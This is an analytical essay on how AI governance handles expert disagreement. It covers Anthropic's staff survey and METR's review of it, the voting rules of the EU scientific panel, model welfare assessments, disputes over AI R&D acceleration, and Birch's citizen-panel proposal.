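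Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five individually and concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It wrote that a more accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

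Following up only with the five dissenters can only reduce dissent, although Anthropic may have been right that some of them misunderstood the question. Suppose anyone asked again would change their answer one time in five. Asking only the five dissenters again would leave four on average, while asking all 16 would leave about six, because around two of the other 11 would switch to dissent. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had received only summaries of them.

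The answer options were a more serious problem. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would both have ticked the lowest box, so 15 matching answers could hide a wide disagreement. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also objected to the survey's wording, which described the survey as a way to rule the threshold in or out and referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

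METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment largely on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

### Panels, auditors and an international report

The EU's scientific panel is further removed from the developers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for a provider of AI systems or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and requires them to publish their declarations of interest. The Commission chooses up to 60 members for two-year terms, with no more than three from any one European country. The panel advises on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods,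 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The panel has two formal powers that depend on a vote. A simple majority of its members can send a "qualified alert" about a suspected systemic risk to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. One third of the members can authorise a request for information from a developer. In both cases, the AI Office decides within two weeks how to respond. It can close an alert without taking action. It can also refuse a request that it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, but must give the panel its reasons.

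The regulation requires the panel's opinions to appear on a public website, apart from confidential material, but it does not require vote counts or dissenting opinions. A company could therefore face an investigation after a vote of 31 to 29 without the public knowing how close it was. The panel's rules must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. If the panel approves an opinion this way, members who had no time to read it will look the same as those who agreed.

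The regulation calls for a multidisciplinary group and sets quotas by nationality, but it doesn't reserve places for particular disciplines. The number of psychologists or philosophers on the panel therefore depends on who applies and whom the Commission selects. That matters little for a question about computing power, but it could decide a vote on whether a model deceives people intentionally.

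*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can easily confirm that a company surveyed 16 employees, but will find it much harder to confirm that the employees were right. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey suggests a useful format for such audits. For each of Anthropic's claims, METR gave separate verdicts on the reasoning and on whether it agreed with the claim. Readers could see that METR accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate, which a simple pass would have hidden.

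That review was voluntary, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. A legally required audit would be much less useful if the developer could suppress an auditor's disagreement.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is different because nobody acts directly on its verdicts. It summarises research for governments and does not recommend policies. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the contributors acknowledged that they disagreed on several questions, large and small, about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The report describes competing views without saying how many contributors hold each one. This avoids an artificial consensus, but readers cannot tell whether the experts are evenly split or only two in a hundred object.

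### Assessments of model welfare

Anthropic also assesses its models' welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for them, if things can go well or badly for a model at all. It first included such an assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4. This is a judgment about minds, and the capability decisions provide little evidence about it.

In the September 2026 assessment, an automated interviewer asked Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, and Anthropic also looked for signs of distress during training and use. Anthropic concluded that the model had a mildly positive view of its situation and that its welfare was broadly similar to that of earlier models. The model's answers were highly consistent across interviews. This is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because a model trained to sound content would also give the same answer every time. The model often raised this possibility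 itself, and the concern it expressed most often was whether its own reports were valid.

Anthropic is assessing the welfare of its own model, and much of its evidence comes from that model. In its summary of the findings, Anthropic does not report how likely its assessors think it is that the model has any welfare, or whether they disagreed about this. Two assessors could both accept that the model's welfare is "broadly similar" to the previous model's, even if one thinks both models have experiences and the other thinks neither does.

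Developers sometimes include outside assessments in their reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, cites findings from Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of those findings to match the latest version of the Eleos report. If an outside assessor disagrees with a developer, readers should be able to see the disagreement in the assessor's own words.

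### Replacing the property with a behaviour

One remedy is to replace expert judgments about the disputed property with a measurement. Anthropic partly does this with a test called CoBench. A model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

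People who disagree about whether the model "really" plans can still accept its score. But the 85% is itself an expert judgment. A low score is evidence that the model can't replace researchers, but a high score wouldn't prove that it can. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the newer model may have spent less effort on each investigation.

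The strongest objection is that measurement can fail just when a decision is close. Tests stop being informative once models do very well on them, which is how Anthropic came to rely on 16 employees. Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, experts may disagree about whether the result is above the threshold, as they did in autumn 2026 over the second part of Anthropic's threshold, whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's progress.

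A METR team spent 11 weeks on that question and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team's main estimate was roughly a doubling on well-defined tasks, but that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. The public version said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the overall factor was above 2.

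Readers of this evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its review or see the unredacted report.

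Part of this dispute is about wording. As Cotra summarises the policy, the standard is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its September system card, Anthropic says it does not see a "sustained, AI-attributable 2×" acceleration. "Sustained" describes the old rate in the first version and the new acceleration in the second. Someone who thinks progress doubled only recently could say the company meets the first standard but not the second.

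Still, the number made the disagreement much narrower. The parties were arguing about whether a factor near 2 had reached 2, how to calculate it, and what had caused it. These questions are easier to investigate than whether a model is as good as a researcher. The definition of a threshold could also specify in advance which benchmarks count, how long the acceleration must last, and what happens if the margin of error includes the threshold.

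This remedy helps little with model welfare. Developers can measure how often a model expresses distress, but experts disagree about what those expressions indicate.

### Publishing splits and dissents

Organisers could also be required to publish how the experts divided and why, which would take little work. For a survey, the developer would report the first answers, the final answers and the reasons for any changes. For the EU panel, each alert could come with the vote count and a short dissent. The AI Office would then know whether it was acting on a vote of 31 to 29 or 58 to 2, and it might find in the dissent a test that could resolve the disagreement.

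The main danger is that disagreement delays action. A company that faces an expensive restriction can cite any dissent as proof that the science is too unsettled to justify acting, and it can fund more research that keeps the question open. Tobacco companies used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer this way for decades. AI developers can benefit from much shorter delays. Anthropic published the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart, so a three-month dispute about one model can continue after the next is released.

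Deciding the consequences of a vote beforehand is a better defence against this than concealing dissent. The statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold overstated their agreement, and its correction gave outsiders a reason to distrust the next survey. Under the EU rules, by contrast, a simple majority is enough for an alert, so 29 dissenters can explain their objections without blocking it. The rules could also set a date by which the AI Office must act if nobody has produced new evidence.

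Publishing how experts split is also of limited use if readers cannot see the evidence behind the split. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the acceleration assessment shared its main judgment, so readers know there was some dissent but not how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who knew exactly how the staff had split still could not judge which side had the better argument. Where secrecy is unavoidable, a second team with full access could review the same material and publish its own verdict.

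### Different thresholds for precaution and permission

Experts don't need to agree on a probability if they can agree on what to do. Suppose a model may have a dangerous capability that would cause 100 units of harm, and a precaution would prevent all of it. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the capability is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the harm. If one expert puts the probability at 5% and another at 40%, both should favor the precaution if it costs less than 5 units.

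| Precaution | Cost | Worth taking above | Expert at 5% | Expert at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | 1 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Three-month delay | 20 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Withdrawing the model | 60 | 60% | No | No |

The experts disagree widely, but this affects only the decision about the delay. A regulator could order the tests at once, reject withdrawal for the time being, and use the results to decide about the delay. The staff survey on Opus 4.6 could not have supported such a decision, because an answer of "below 50%" does not show whether the probability is above 1% or above 20%.

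The EU panel can request information if a third of its members agree, but it needs a majority to issue an alert. Suppose 42% of experts think a model has some worrying capability, and the panel's 60 members are a random sample of those experts. By our calculation, about 93% of such panels would have enough votes to request information, but only about 8% would have enough to issue an alert.

A developer could instead have to convince more than a bare majority of a panel to get permission. If at least four of five experts had to agree that a model lacked a capability, and 58% of the field thought so, 30% of panels would give permission, compared with 65% under majority rule. But two panels would still reach opposite decisions 42% of the time, compared with 46% under majority rule. A stricter threshold therefore makes wrongful permission rarer and wrongful refusal more common, but does little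 to make decisions more consistent.

Critics can object that this gives a committed minority too much power. In a large enough field, some experts will always believe that a model is dangerous, or that it can suffer, and a low threshold lets them trigger one precaution after another. The total cost may be high even if each precaution costs little. The estimates of cost and harm are also disputable, and whoever chooses them largely determines the result. If one side puts the harm at 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold for withdrawing the model falls from 60% to 6%.

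The EU rules limit the first problem by letting the AI Office judge whether a request is necessary and proportionate, but an office under political pressure can turn down a justified request. Having to give reasons is some protection, and it would be stronger if the reasons were public. A regulator could also set expiry dates for precautions that recur with every model, so that each one lapses unless a new vote or test supports it.

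### Birch's division of labour between experts and citizens

Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) offers a different solution, written for questions about which beings can feel, including animals, unresponsive patients and AI. Under his proposal, experts identify the views that a reasonable person could hold given the evidence, without having to decide which theory of consciousness is correct. If there is a realistic possibility that a system is sentient on one of those views, and the evidence is good enough to design precautions, the system becomes a "sentience candidate".

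A panel of randomly chosen citizens then considers what to do about it. Birch asks them to judge whether each proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. Citizens might decide, for example, that a developer should let a model end abusive conversations, which would burden the developer very little, but that it need not ask for the model's consent before retraining it.

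This division of labour could make expert panels much more consistent, because the experts would answer an easier question. A sceptic who is confident that a model has no feelings may still accept that the opposite view is reasonable. If experts are split 58 to 42 on whether the model has feelings, but 90% consider the minority view reasonable, two panels of five would contradict each other only 2% of the time. The method also leaves decisions about acceptable costs and risks to people who can represent the public, which technical knowledge alone does not qualify anyone to do.

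The strongest objection is that experts can dispute what counts as "reasonable" as much as what counts as "conscious". Those who favour a biological theory may think it is confused to suggest that a language model has feelings. If so, the disagreement about consciousness becomes a disagreement about which views to admit. A panel that shared the view of Seth, Block and Tononi might never name a language model as a candidate, while a more permissive panel might admit nearly every view and give the citizens little guidance.

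Lay readers of the Claude 3 Opus passages reacted to the same style in opposite ways, so two citizens' panels could disagree as easily as two expert panels, particularly if they talked to the model before deciding. Showing the panels a summary of the experts' reasons first might help, but it would give the summary's writer considerable influence.

A citizens' panel may also be too slow, because it needs months to recruit members, hear evidence and deliberate, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The panel could instead decide in advance how to respond to a class of systems, such as any model that experts name as a sentience candidate, and review those decisions every year or two.

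Birch's proposal is harder to apply to capabilities. Citizens can't judge whether a speed-up is 1.97 or 2, and much of the evidence may be confidential. But whether the threshold should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3 depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Anthropic currently makes that choice for them. A regulator could leave the measurement to experts and ask a citizens' panel how much acceleration should require outside approval.
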